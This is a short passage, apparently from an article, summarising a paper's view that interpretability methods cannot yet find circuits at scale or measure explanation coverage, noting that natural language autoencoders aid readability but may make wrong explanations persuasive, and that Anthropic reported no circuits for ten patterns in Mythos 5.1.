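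According to the paper, current methods fail on two critical requirements: finding circuits automatically at scale, and translating explanations faithfully while measuring their coverage. Natural language autoencoders make explanations far easier for non-specialists to read, which helps with translation but could also make a wrong explanation more persuasive. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic did not report a circuit behind any of the ten patterns or estimate how much of the relevant computation the explanations captured.
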